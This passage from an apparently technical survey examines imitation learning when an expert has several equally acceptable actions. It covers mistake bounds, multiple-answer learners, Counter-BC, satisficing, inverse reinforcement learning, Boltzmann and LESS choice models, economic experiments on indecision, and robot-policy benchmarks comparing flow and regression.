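The expert may take any optimal action in each state, for any reason, including what happened earlier, so it does not need a fixed policy. The states must still be independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore covers a driver who changes her habits halfway through the log, or a team of drivers with different habits, as long as every recorded action is optimal under the same reward.

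For an expert who sometimes errs, Joshi and colleagues adjust the weights gradually, so that one bad demonstration cannot eliminate the true reward. This makes the guarantee much weaker. If nothing is known about the expert's quality, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, where ε is the permitted loss. In the example with 1,000 reward functions, the bound rises from about 3,100 demonstrations to about 750,000. Joshi and colleagues note that a similar method, which Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007, already achieves this rate.

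The larger obstacle is computation. A direct implementation stores a weight for every reward function, and a network with a billion 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ reward functions. The learner also has to find the answer with the highest weighted vote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 words, too many to check one by one. Joshi and colleagues expect that simpler approximations are possible, but they leave open whether these would beat ordinary fine-tuning. It is also unclear which reward class to use, since pretraining produces a policy, not a set of candidate rewards.

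The theory covers only finite hypothesis classes, but most real models have continuous parameters. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) removes this restriction. It replaces the number of hypotheses with a measure of how many mistakes an adversary could force by choosing the states and demonstrations, while keeping at least one hypothesis consistent with everything shown. This measure gives the exact number of unavoidable mistakes for any class, finite or infinite, if the learner has a finite set of actions and one hypothesis is exactly right.

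Without an exactly correct hypothesis, the situation changes sharply. Pour and colleagues measure regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis has the wrong set of acceptable actions. How fast regret can grow over $T$ rounds depends on what the learner sees after acting:

| Feedback in each round | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| One acceptable action | Can be proportional to $T$, even with three hypotheses |
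| One acceptable action, and whether the learner's own was acceptable | At most about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| The whole set of acceptable actions | At most about $\sqrt{T\log T}$, and constant for some classes |

Ordinary demonstrations provide only the feedback in the top row. Users who mark a chatbot's answers as good or bad provide the extra information in the second row. This suggests that adding a few ratings to existing demonstrations could be more useful than collecting more demonstrations.

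Pour and colleagues also object to a measure that Joshi and colleagues used for this case, which compares the learner with whichever hypothesis allows the most demonstrated answers. A hypothesis that allows every answer always does best on this measure, and under that hypothesis no answer the learner gives would count as wrong.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, where each rule the learner considers gives a single answer. In their example, people label photographs that contain several animals. One person names the animal nearest the centre, another the largest, and a third the one closest to the camera, and all three labels are acceptable. A label of "dog" does not refute a rule that would have said "cat", since both may be acceptable. The learner must therefore track which groups of rules could together account for the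 labels it has seen. This works if the acceptable labels are always exactly those that some fixed group of rules would give. Shao and colleagues prove that without this condition, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even with only two rules.

In an example from Pour and colleagues, either answer 1 is acceptable for every question or answer 2 is, and the learner does not know which. Each question also has one other acceptable answer, drawn at random from 3 to 100, and the expert always gives that one. Her answers contain no information about whether 1 or 2 is acceptable, so the learner will be wrong at least half the time on average, even though one of two simple rules, always answering 1 or always answering 2, is never wrong. An engineer who models acceptable actions does not have to describe the expert's habits, but the results depend heavily on having the right hypotheses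 about the task.

### Giving more than one answer

A programmer can ask a language model for several versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. Joshi and colleagues extend their method to this case, in which a learner returns $k$ answers and receives the reward of the best one. With an optimal expert, the maximum number of mistakes falls from $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$, where $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions. For 1,000 reward functions and three answers, the maximum falls from 9 to 4.

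The benefit is much larger when the expert is imperfect, as Chakraborty and Ma (2026) show in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*. They consider a single question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is correct. The expert answers correctly with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is 60% if $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A learner that guesses is right 50% of the time, which is 10 percentage points worse than the expert and twice the permitted loss of $\varepsilon$.

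A learner that returns one answer therefore has to work out which answer the expert gives more often. At ε = 0.05, the expert gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and it takes about 100 recordings to put that rate two standard errors from an even split. At ε = 0.01, the rate is 52%, and the same confidence takes about 2,500 recordings. Dividing the tolerance ε by five multiplies the data needed by 25, which is the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. A learner that returns both $a$ and $b$ is certain to include the correct answer and needs no recordings.

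Chakraborty and Ma prove that this advantage is general. For any $k \ge 2$ and an expert of any quality, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{3\log|\mathcal R|}{\log k} + 3\log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right)$$

demonstrations. In the example with 1,000 reward functions, this is about 800 for two answers and 380 for ten, compared with about 750,000 for one answer. The exact ratio depends on the constants in the two proofs, but Chakraborty and Ma also prove that a learner with one answer cannot avoid the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate in the worst case.

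The algorithm first chooses the answer with the highest weighted vote, then repeatedly adds the answer that gains the most weight from hypotheses the earlier answers did not satisfy. After seeing the expert's answer, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that only the expert satisfied by $1 + k/4$, and the weight of each that only the learner satisfied by 3/4. Because the weights never reach zero, a hypothesis can regain weight after the expert makes an error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm applies the same steps to a series of thresholds, such as "scores at least 0.3".

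The comparison favours the learner, since it sets the best of $k$ answers against a single answer from the expert. It is fair only if the best answer can be identified, as it can with a test suite for code. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an unreliable checker for future work. They also assume a finite reward class and an exact search for the best set of answers, so their method has the same computational problem. In many physical tasks the learner can give only one answer, as when a car must pass a crate on one side or the other.

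### Treating nearby actions as equally good

For continuous actions, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* presents a method called Counter-BC, which makes the much simpler assumption that a person who demonstrated one action might equally have meant, or been happy with, any action close to it. For each recorded action $a$ in state $s$, the method defines a set $C(s,a)$ of all actions within a radius Δ of $a$. The policy may concentrate on any action in that set.

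The loss for one recording is

$$-\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \hat\pi(a'\mid s)\,\log \pi(a'\mid s),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy π restricted to the set and rescaled to add up to 1. If $\pi(C)$ is the total probability that the policy gives to the set, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the loss equals

$$H(\hat\pi) - \log \pi(C).$$

The first term penalises spreading probability across actions within the set, and the second penalises putting probability outside it. The loss is zero when the policy puts all its probability on any single action in the set. With Δ = 0, the set contains only the recorded action, and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

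Suppose a driver on an empty road is indifferent among speeds from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour, and is recorded at 41, 44 and 49 in nearly identical conditions. With a radius of 5, the three sets run from 36 to 46, from 39 to 49 and from 44 to 54. All of them contain 45, so the policy can achieve zero loss by driving at 45 throughout, without memorising the fluctuations.

Twenty people provided demonstrations to test Counter-BC, controlling three simulated systems and then a robot arm that played air hockey. Averaged across the amounts of data tested, policies trained with Counter-BC scored 10% higher than those trained with ordinary cloning at a simulated road junction and 39% higher at balancing a pole on a cart. On an existing set of demonstrations in which six people moved a can with a robot arm, the improvement was 21%. In air hockey, with 50 policies trained per method, Counter-BC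 policies hit the puck more often than those trained with any of the three alternatives. Counter-BC took about five times as long to train as ordinary cloning.

These results show that treating nearby actions as interchangeable helps with the kind of data ordinary people produce, but not how much of the variation came from indifference. Participants sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre, and in the synthetic tests the researchers added random errors to optimal actions. The method treats small errors and small indifferent variations the same way, which is convenient because they are rarely distinguishable in a log.

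The method's weakness is that closeness is a poor guide to what is acceptable. A speed of 54 is close to 49 but may be illegal, and passing a crate on the right is just as good as passing it on the left, though the two actions are far apart. The researchers recommend a radius between 0.2 and 0.5 after rescaling the actions to a maximum size of 1, and found that too large a radius can make the policy worse than ordinary cloning. At the crate, where left is +1 and right is −1, a radius of 1 would put "straight on" in the acceptable set for every recording, so a policy that always drove into the crate would have zero loss.

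*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* acknowledges that its method is unsuited to tasks with several distinct modes, such as a robot passing an obstacle on either side. It predicts that the policy will settle on one side. That would be a good outcome if any acceptable action will do, but the loss does not ensure it. With a radius of 0.4, the sets for left and right do not overlap, and a policy that always goes left has an infinite loss on every recording of a right pass. A model that can represent both sides would minimise the loss by copying the recorded 70–30 split. The policies in the experiments output a single bell curve for each state. If the same picture appears equally often with left and right passes, the curve with the lowest loss is again centred on the crate.

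### Good enough for the person who demonstrated

An expert's actions may be acceptable to her without being optimal. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in the 1950s. He argued that people facing a hard decision often settle for an option that meets their standards and stop looking for the best one. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to demonstrations. A beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be satisfied because it did not crash. The learner must then produce behaviour that she would also accept, without access to her standards or to how she weighs one fault against another.

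Their solution is to do at least as well as she did on every count. The engineer lists features that make behaviour costly, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. If the learner's landing has no higher cost than the demonstration on any feature, she must accept it however she weighs the features, as long as she never prefers a higher cost. For feature $k$, training penalises

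$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k(\text{learner}) - f_k(\text{expert})) + 1\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the cost and $\alpha_k$ sets a safety margin. The penalty disappears once the learner beats the demonstration by at least $1/\alpha_k$.

When trained on demonstrations from people playing a lunar landing game, the main version of the method scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the people and −75 for behaviour cloning. Across five simulated tasks, the method met the standard for acceptability, which is to beat the demonstrations on every feature, more consistently than the alternatives. However, an adversarial method did better on two tasks, and behaviour cloning did far better on another.

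If the listed features leave out which side of the crate the car passes on, the method automatically ignores the driver's habit. However, someone has to choose those features or rank demonstrations so that a network can learn them. The main version also has to practise the task during training, so a log alone is not enough.

### What the learner no longer knows

A learner trained to find any acceptable action cannot predict which one a person will take. Joshi and colleagues' policy assigns probabilities to the acceptable actions, but these depend on the order of the recordings and how the algorithm breaks ties in its vote. If both sides of every crate are known to be safe, the vote is tied at every crate. A learner that breaks ties to the left will then always go left, even if the driver in the log always goes right. An oncoming car that used this learner to predict her path would get the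 side wrong every time.

The learner may also miss local conventions, such as swerving left to avoid oncoming cars. It will follow this convention reliably only if the reward class contains a hypothesis that makes swerving right unacceptable. If every hypothesis allows swerving in either direction, no number of recordings will make it reliable.

The learner can also take actions that no expert took. In the example with three crates, it passed the first crate on the left, which was unsafe and which the driver never did. A tabular clone that had seen her at that crate would have passed it on the right, as she did. The mistake bound limits how often such errors happen but not how serious they are, and it applies only if one of the hypotheses is true.

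## The view that the learner should infer values and a rule of choice

A clone may predict the driver well, but it cannot identify which parts of her driving matter to her. In a third approach, the learner infers what the driver values and assumes or learns a rule that turns those values into choices. It can then act on the values alone, or use the values and the rule together to predict what she will do.

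Inferring the expert's values is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward under which observed behaviour appears most optimal. A planning program can then use that reward to work out what to do in situations the driver never met. If the inferred reward is for arriving soon without hitting anything, it applies to a fallen tree as well as to a crate.

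It is hard to infer people's values without also inferring their rule of choice. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed with his host's summary that finding out what people are trying to do requires finding out how they are trying to do it. One of Shah's examples is that people often give the future less weight than they rationally should. If a driver speeds today and regrets the fine next month, a learner that assumes she plans perfectly will wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind fines.

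### Keeping to one habit out of two

Inferred values have an advantage over cloning when the learner can reproduce only one of a person's habits. Suppose the driver passes half her crates on the left, where there is plenty of room, and half on the right, through a gap beside a wall that requires very fine steering. Both ways work for her. The learner's network can reproduce the left pass but can't steer finely enough for the right one.

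A clone will attempt the right-hand gap half the time, because log loss heavily penalizes leaving out an action the expert takes so often. If six in ten of those attempts hit the wall, it fails at 30% of crates. A learner that reasons about values can treat her frequent left passes as evidence that passing on the left is good enough, since otherwise she wouldn't do it. It can then go left every time and avoid the right-hand gap, which it can't manage reliably.

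This argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the learner can discover that it can't manage the gap, which takes practice or a simulator because the recordings only show someone who can. The second is that the left pass is good whenever the learner uses it, which is false if the expert was steering round a lorry that the camera missed. The learner also doesn't need the full reward for this, because knowing which actions are acceptable would be enough.

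### Why many rewards fit the same driving

Suppose the driver always passes on the left. If the only requirement is that her recorded actions be optimal, a reward fits whenever left scores at least as high as the alternatives. All of these do:

| Left | Right | Straight on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Either side will do |
| 100 | 99 | 0 | She slightly prefers the left |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Passing on the right is as bad as hitting the crate |
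| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing matters |

Under the last reward, all actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including hers. No recording of any driver could therefore be evidence against this reward. It is also useless, because a learner that maximises it has no reason to avoid driving into the crate.

Variety in the log narrows the possibilities a little. If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right, and every recorded action is optimal, then left and right must have equal rewards. But going straight on may have the same reward, because the learner cannot tell from the log whether she avoided the crate for a reason.

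Tasks with several steps leave still more freedom. Suppose we pay the driver 5 points for entering a village and take them back when she leaves. The totals for all routes that start and end outside the village stay the same, so no choice changes. In general, take any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, where γ is the discount. Along an endless route the additions cancel in pairs:

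$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the optimal sets do not change, and this freedom is harmless for a learner that only needs to act well. The freedom in the table can harm such a learner because it changes the optimal set. The optimal actions are left and right under the first reward, only left under the second and third, and all three under the last.

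The engineer therefore has to add a requirement. Maximum-margin methods, which Jarrett and colleagues list among the main approaches, look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the all-zero reward. But if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the reward with the widest margin for a driver who always passes on the left is the third row of the table, where passing on the right scores no better than a collision, so the method again turns an arbitrary choice into a rule.

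Another remedy is to assume that people sometimes choose worse actions, but less often than better ones. If the expert chooses evenly among equally valued actions, the all-zero reward implies that she hits the crate on one pass in three. The probability of 100 passes without a collision would then be about $2.5\times10^{-18}$, so the log is evidence against that reward.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

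The usual rule of this kind goes back to an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. The axiom implies that the odds between two options a person sometimes chooses do not depend on what else is available. If a driver takes the coast road twice as often as the motorway when those are the only two roads, she still does so after a third road opens.

The formula follows in two steps. Choose one option as a yardstick, and let $v(a)$ be the odds of option $a$ against it. Because these odds are the same in every set of options, the probabilities in any set are proportional to $v$. They also add up to 1, so

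$$P(a)=\frac{v(a)}{\sum_b v(b)}.$$

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace how roboticists got from here to their standard model of people. They assume that $v$ grows exponentially with reward, which gives the Boltzmann choice rule:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta r(s,b)}}.$$

The number β is the rationality parameter. At the crate, with a reward of 1 for passing on either side and 0 for hitting it, the probabilities are:

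| β | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |

A larger β makes collisions rarer but leaves left and right equally likely. The rule always gives actions of equal value equal probabilities, so it treats an indifferent expert as tossing a fair coin, although an indifferent driver may also go left every time.

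When β is very large, the Boltzmann rule becomes an even choice among all optimal actions. That was the assumption in the example with 11 correct answers, where maximum likelihood gave the wrong hypothesis because the expert had a favourite answer. Inferring rewards with a large β carries the same risk.

The same formula comes out of a different starting point, called maximum entropy. Jarrett and colleagues include it among their models of how a decision-maker plans. The planner maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

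$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy in that state, $-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$, and α sets the size of the bonus. If there is only one choice, moving a little probability from action $b$ to action $a$ changes the total at the rate $(r_a-\alpha\log p_a)-(r_b-\alpha\log p_b)$. At the maximum, no such move increases the total, so $r_a-\alpha\log p_a$ is the same for every action. Therefore $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{r_a/\alpha}$, which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/α.

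For a journey with many steps, roboticists usually apply the rule to whole routes, making a route's probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. If actions have predictable results and rewards are not discounted, this gives the same behaviour as the maximum-entropy planner.

### How a habit becomes a preference

Suppose both sides of the crate are equally good and the driver goes left 90% of the time out of habit. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of 9 to 1 have to come from a difference in reward:

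$$e^{\beta(r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}})}=9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}}=\frac{\ln 9}{\beta}\approx\frac{2.2}{\beta}.$$

For a 70–30 driver the difference is 0.85/β. The true difference is zero in both cases.

How much this matters depends on β, which choices at the crate cannot determine because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other choices can supply a scale. Suppose that elsewhere in the log, she takes the faster of two roads 73% of the time when it saves a minute. If we measure reward in minutes saved, β is about 1, and her habit at the crate looks like a preference worth 2.2 minutes. A navigation system built on these values would send her on a useless two-minute detour to pass a crate on the left.

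A driver who always goes left is harder to model, because no finite difference in value fits her choices perfectly. Adding one imaginary recording of a pass on each side keeps the estimate finite. The inferred preference for the left is then ln 101, or 4.6 minutes, after 100 left passes, and 9.2 minutes after 10,000. As she repeats the habit, the learner infers that she would give up more time to keep it, even though she doesn't care which side she takes.

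A natural repair is to give habit its own place in the rule. One of the planners in Jarrett and colleagues' list pays a penalty for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$, instead of receiving a bonus for entropy. For a single choice this leads to

$$P(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}.$$

If the default is 90–10 and the rewards are equal, the driver goes left 90% of the time. But the engineer can recover only the product of the two factors from the log. Odds of 9 to 1 could come entirely from habit, entirely from preference, or from a habit of 3 to 1 and a preference worth 1.1 minutes, which multiplies the odds by another 3. To separate the two, the engineer must already know of some state where both actions are equally good, or make an assumption about where the habit comes from.

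Savage's test, which adds a small bonus to the option the person passed over, cannot distinguish habit from preference within this formula. If going right saves ten seconds, the formula predicts that the share of left passes falls from 90% to 88% in either case. A real driver whose habit only settles ties would presumably go right nearly every time. The test could therefore reveal her indifference, but to represent it the engineer would need a different rule, in which habit stops affecting her choice as soon as she notices a difference between the options.

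### When two options are nearly the same

The rule also goes wrong when some options are near copies of each other. Suppose there are three equally good routes round the crate, one on the left and two on the right that differ by a hand's width. The Boltzmann rule gives each route a probability of 1/3, so it predicts that she will go left a third of the time. But a person who picks a side first, and is indifferent between the two sides, would go left half the time. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this weakness of Luce's axiom in 1960.

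If the driver does go left half the time, fitting the rule again produces a preference that she doesn't have. To match her choices, the rule must give left twice the weight of each right-hand route, which makes left worth ln 2/β more, or about 42 seconds on the earlier scale.

The number of routes on a real road is not well defined, because a car can follow infinitely many slightly different paths, and a wider gap contains more of them. The same problem arises further along a journey. Suppose the left-hand road runs straight to town, while the right-hand road later forks into two lanes that take equally long. The maximum-entropy driver takes each of the three equal routes with probability 1/3, and so goes right at the crate two times in three. In the step-by-step version, the fork adds α ln 2 to the value of turning right, as a reward for having more ways to continue.

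Bobu and colleagues start their correction from an economic model in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "on the right", and then an option that has it. With one route on the left and two on the right, this gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Grouping routes this way requires sharp categories, which continuous paths do not have, so Bobu and colleagues use degrees of similarity instead. Their rule, called LESS, divides each route's weight by its total similarity to all available routes, itself included. For a finite set of routes,

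$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')}.$$

Scaled so that identical routes have a similarity $s$ of 1, it falls towards 0 along a bell curve as their features move apart. These features are measurable properties such as length or distance from an obstacle. If the left route resembles neither of the others, its probability depends on how alike the two right-hand routes are:

| Similarity of the two right-hand routes | Probability of going left |
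|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 50% |

If the bell curve is very narrow, no two routes count as similar, and if it is very wide, all routes count as equally similar. In both cases the division changes nothing and the result is the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically by choosing the one that best fits the spread of features in a sample of routes.

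Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people to test the rule in an online study. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route from start to goal. One group could go left or right along mirror-image routes of equal length. The other group had the same two routes plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Both groups also saw a longer route through the obstacle as an attention check, and the researchers excluded three people who failed it.

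In the first group, 47.5% went left. From that figure, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts no change. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

The second group had only 37 people, so a 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 25% to 56%. The interval narrowly excludes the Boltzmann figure, which is itself based on the choices of 40 people in the first group. The study is therefore modest evidence that people group similar routes. It compared choices by different people rather than repeated choices by one person, so it cannot show whether anyone's choice was random. Within the right-hand group, participants somewhat favoured one of the three routes, although both rules predicted an even split.

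Bobu and colleagues then simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from people who follow LESS and 1,200 from people who follow the Boltzmann rule, and used each rule to infer rewards. Each rule gave more accurate estimates of the true reward when the simulated people followed it, so the correction helps only to the extent that real people follow LESS.

In a further experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. The researchers compared each demonstration with a random sample of possible movements. In the laptop task, LESS inferred more consistent preferences across samples than the Boltzmann rule did when the samples held 10, 30 or 100 movements, but not when they held 300 or 1,000. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The participants' true preferences were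 unknown, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

### Indifferent or undecided

Every method so far assigns a number to each option, so it can represent only a preference between two options or indifference. People can also be unable to compare two options. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to distinguish this from indifference by watching what a person chooses.

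*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) restates the test. A person who is indifferent between two options treats them alike in comparison with everything else. If she prefers a third option to one of them, she also prefers it to the other. For example, if she is indifferent between passing on the left and on the right, she should prefer a left pass that saves five seconds to both. In contrast, someone torn between the coast road and the motorway prefers a coast road that is five seconds quicker to the ordinary coast road, but still doesn't prefer it to the motorway.

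An example adapted from Ok and Tserenjigmid shows how this can appear in a log. A driver chooses between two of three options at a time: the coast road, the motorway, and the motorway with roadworks. She takes the coast road half the time against the motorway, whether or not the motorway has roadworks. But she never chooses the motorway with roadworks over the clear motorway. If she were indifferent in the first two comparisons, all three options would tie, which contradicts the third. It is more reasonable to conclude that she cannot compare the coast road with either version of the motorway.

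No set of rewards fits this driver under the Boltzmann rule. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the maximum-likelihood fit places the coast road midway between the two motorways:

| Comparison | Her choices | Best Boltzmann fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway over coast road | 50% | 68% |
| Coast road over roadworks | 50% | 68% |
| Clear motorway over roadworks | 100% | 82% |

The learner would expect her to sit in roadworks nearly one time in five when the same road is clear, which she never does.

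Ok and Tserenjigmid also give a formal test for whether indifference could explain all of a person's varied choices. The test is easy to pass because it checks only which options she ever takes, not how often. The Boltzmann rule gives every option some probability, so a driver who followed it exactly would pass as indifferent among all options, including hitting the crate. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the test as a way to rule out indifference, not to prove it. If a person takes one option 99% of the time, a heavily biased way of breaking ties could explain her choices, but they find it more plausible that she prefers that option and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. It is harder to judge which explanation is right when the split is 90–10.

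### Asking the same question again

Economists have tested directly whether varied choices come from indifference by asking people the same question several times. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid one of four amounts, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In three pairs, one lottery was at least as good as the other on every measure of chance and payout. In three more, one was clearly better. The other four pairs were hard, with no obvious winner. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with twenty tokens worth a dollar.

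In the first part of the experiment, the researchers repeated questions far apart and without warning. In a later part, they asked each question three times in a row and told the students so in advance. They paid for only one randomly chosen round from these two parts, so a student could not combine payoffs from different answers.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. Forgetting an earlier answer or a drift in tastes during the session should not cause such changes within a minute. Nearly all the changes were in the hard pairs. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had changed answers when the repetitions came in a row said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

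The students could also sometimes pay one token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. This is difficult to explain by indifference, because someone who doesn't mind which lottery she gets can take either one and keep the token.

Agranov and Ortoleva have two further reasons for rejecting indifference as the explanation for varied choices. Indifference should produce varied choices only when two lotteries are worth almost exactly the same, which should be rare, but varied answers were common in their data. Differences in expected utility, a standard measure of a lottery's worth to a person, also did little to predict varied answers.

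Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute the last point. They observe that the hard pairs all had small differences in utility and the easy pairs large ones, with nothing in between, so utility can explain little more once a statistical model includes a label for "hard". In a new experiment, they used 20 lottery pairs to estimate each participant's utilities and another 37, most of intermediate difficulty, to test them. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference, as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

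They also found that people chose a coin toss more often when they were near indifference. When participants were charged for the coin, they took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never took it. When people could explicitly choose a mixture of the two lotteries, the mixture they chose did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise but attribute most inconsistency to noise in how the brain compares values.

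This reply strengthens the case for a value-based rule, but the original data are still a problem for its simplest form. In one of the pairs with a strictly better option, the students chose between 17 tokens for certain and a lottery that paid 17 or 18 with equal chances. The lottery pays only half a token, or 2.5 cents, more on average, yet only 6% of the students ever changed their answer across distant repetitions. In a hard pair with an average difference of 5.5 tokens, 45% did. A Boltzmann rule based on average payouts, with one β for both questions, predicts more switching in the first pair. Allowing for attitudes to risk could shrink the difference in value between the options in the hard pair, but probably for only some of the students. Switching seems to depend on how easily people can compare two options as well as on how much the options differ in value.

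Varied choices in a log may come from hard comparisons, and a learner may not detect a true tie between similar actions until a small advantage breaks it. For example, a driver might reliably pass a crate on the slightly wider side, but waver every morning between the coast road and the motorway because the two routes are hard to compare.

The Boltzmann rule also assumes that each choice is independent of earlier ones, which is false when someone varies her choices deliberately. She picks the second lottery partly because she picked the first one last time. The rule could match how often she picks each lottery and still predict her next choice badly.

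Other experiments suggest that the taste for variety depends on the kind of choice. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review a study in which people divided money between themselves and someone else. About a third preferred to let a coin choose between keeping more and sharing equally. When the choice was between money and a mug, both for themselves, only 6% preferred the coin. Steering round a crate is closer to the second case, since either side is equally safe and the driver has nothing to hedge.

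## Whether robot demonstrations contain choices that a model must represent

The crate example was designed to contain a tie, but we have to examine recordings of real robot tasks to know whether they contain many. This matters in practice because a policy that samples from a distribution usually takes longer to train and run than one that outputs a single action.

Roboticists have commonly assumed that ties between equally good actions are frequent. Diffusion and flow policies often outperform regression policies, and the usual explanation is that people demonstrate the same task in different ways and regression averages them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that can be picked up by its handle or its rim, where the average of the two grasps may be useless.

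Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks and rejected it for most of them. Their results are the strongest evidence that ties matter less in robot data than the theory suggests, although they ran some of their tests on trained policies rather than on the demonstrations.

### The same networks with and without noise

Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair because the generative policies used large modern networks and the regression policies used older ones. They trained each of three networks designed for diffusion policies both as a flow policy, which turned noise into an action in nine steps, and as a regression policy, which always received zeros in place of the noise and predicted the action directly. They also fine-tuned π0, a large pre-trained robot model, in both ways on LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks.

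The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. Four of the benchmarks show the pattern. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can sometimes go round either side. Kitchen has 566 demonstrations, in each of which a person completes four chores in any order. Transport requires close coordination over a long task, and Tool-Hang requires precise insertion. The table gives the best network's highest score when the policy received exact positions instead of camera images.

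| Task | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 95% | 98% |
| Kitchen | 98% | 100% |
| Transport (skilled demonstrators) | 68% | 88% |
| Tool-Hang | 68% | 86% |

The gaps are large in the tasks that require precision, but not in the two tasks best known for offering a choice. The gap on Transport also depends on the input. With camera images, the best regression policy scored 94% and the best flow policy scored 84%.

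A regression policy trained on absolute error predicts the median instead of the mean, which often keeps it from choosing an action between two modes. If averaging were the main problem, this change should have removed much of it. Regression improved in most of the tests, but flow stayed ahead. On Tool-Hang, flow's lead, averaged over the three networks, narrowed from 32 to 23 percentage points.

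### Looking for separate choices

Pan and colleagues then checked whether the flow policies had learned separate modes. They picked states where a choice seemed most likely: the T-shaped block in Push-T seen from its axis of symmetry, the start of the Kitchen task, and the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang, where human demonstrators pause for varying lengths of time. In each state, they sampled many actions from the policy, starting from different noise. In Push-T, every sampled path went around the same side of the block. In the other two tasks, the actions formed one cloud without distinct clusters. They also estimated how good each action was by letting the policy continue from it, and found the best actions spread evenly through the cloud.

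Their second test replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. At the crate this would be disastrous for a policy that samples left (+1) and right (−1) equally often, because the mean of 64 draws is typically within about 0.125 of zero, which is straight ahead. In the benchmarks it made little difference:

| Task | Mean of 64 samples | One random sample | Noise fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
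| Tool-Hang | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| Kitchen | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Push-T | 95% | 97% | 97% |

This test can miss a tie that does no lasting harm. For example, a car far from the crate can drive straight on for a moment and choose a side once it has drifted slightly off centre. But the scores rule out policies that depend on sampling one of two incompatible actions at a critical moment.

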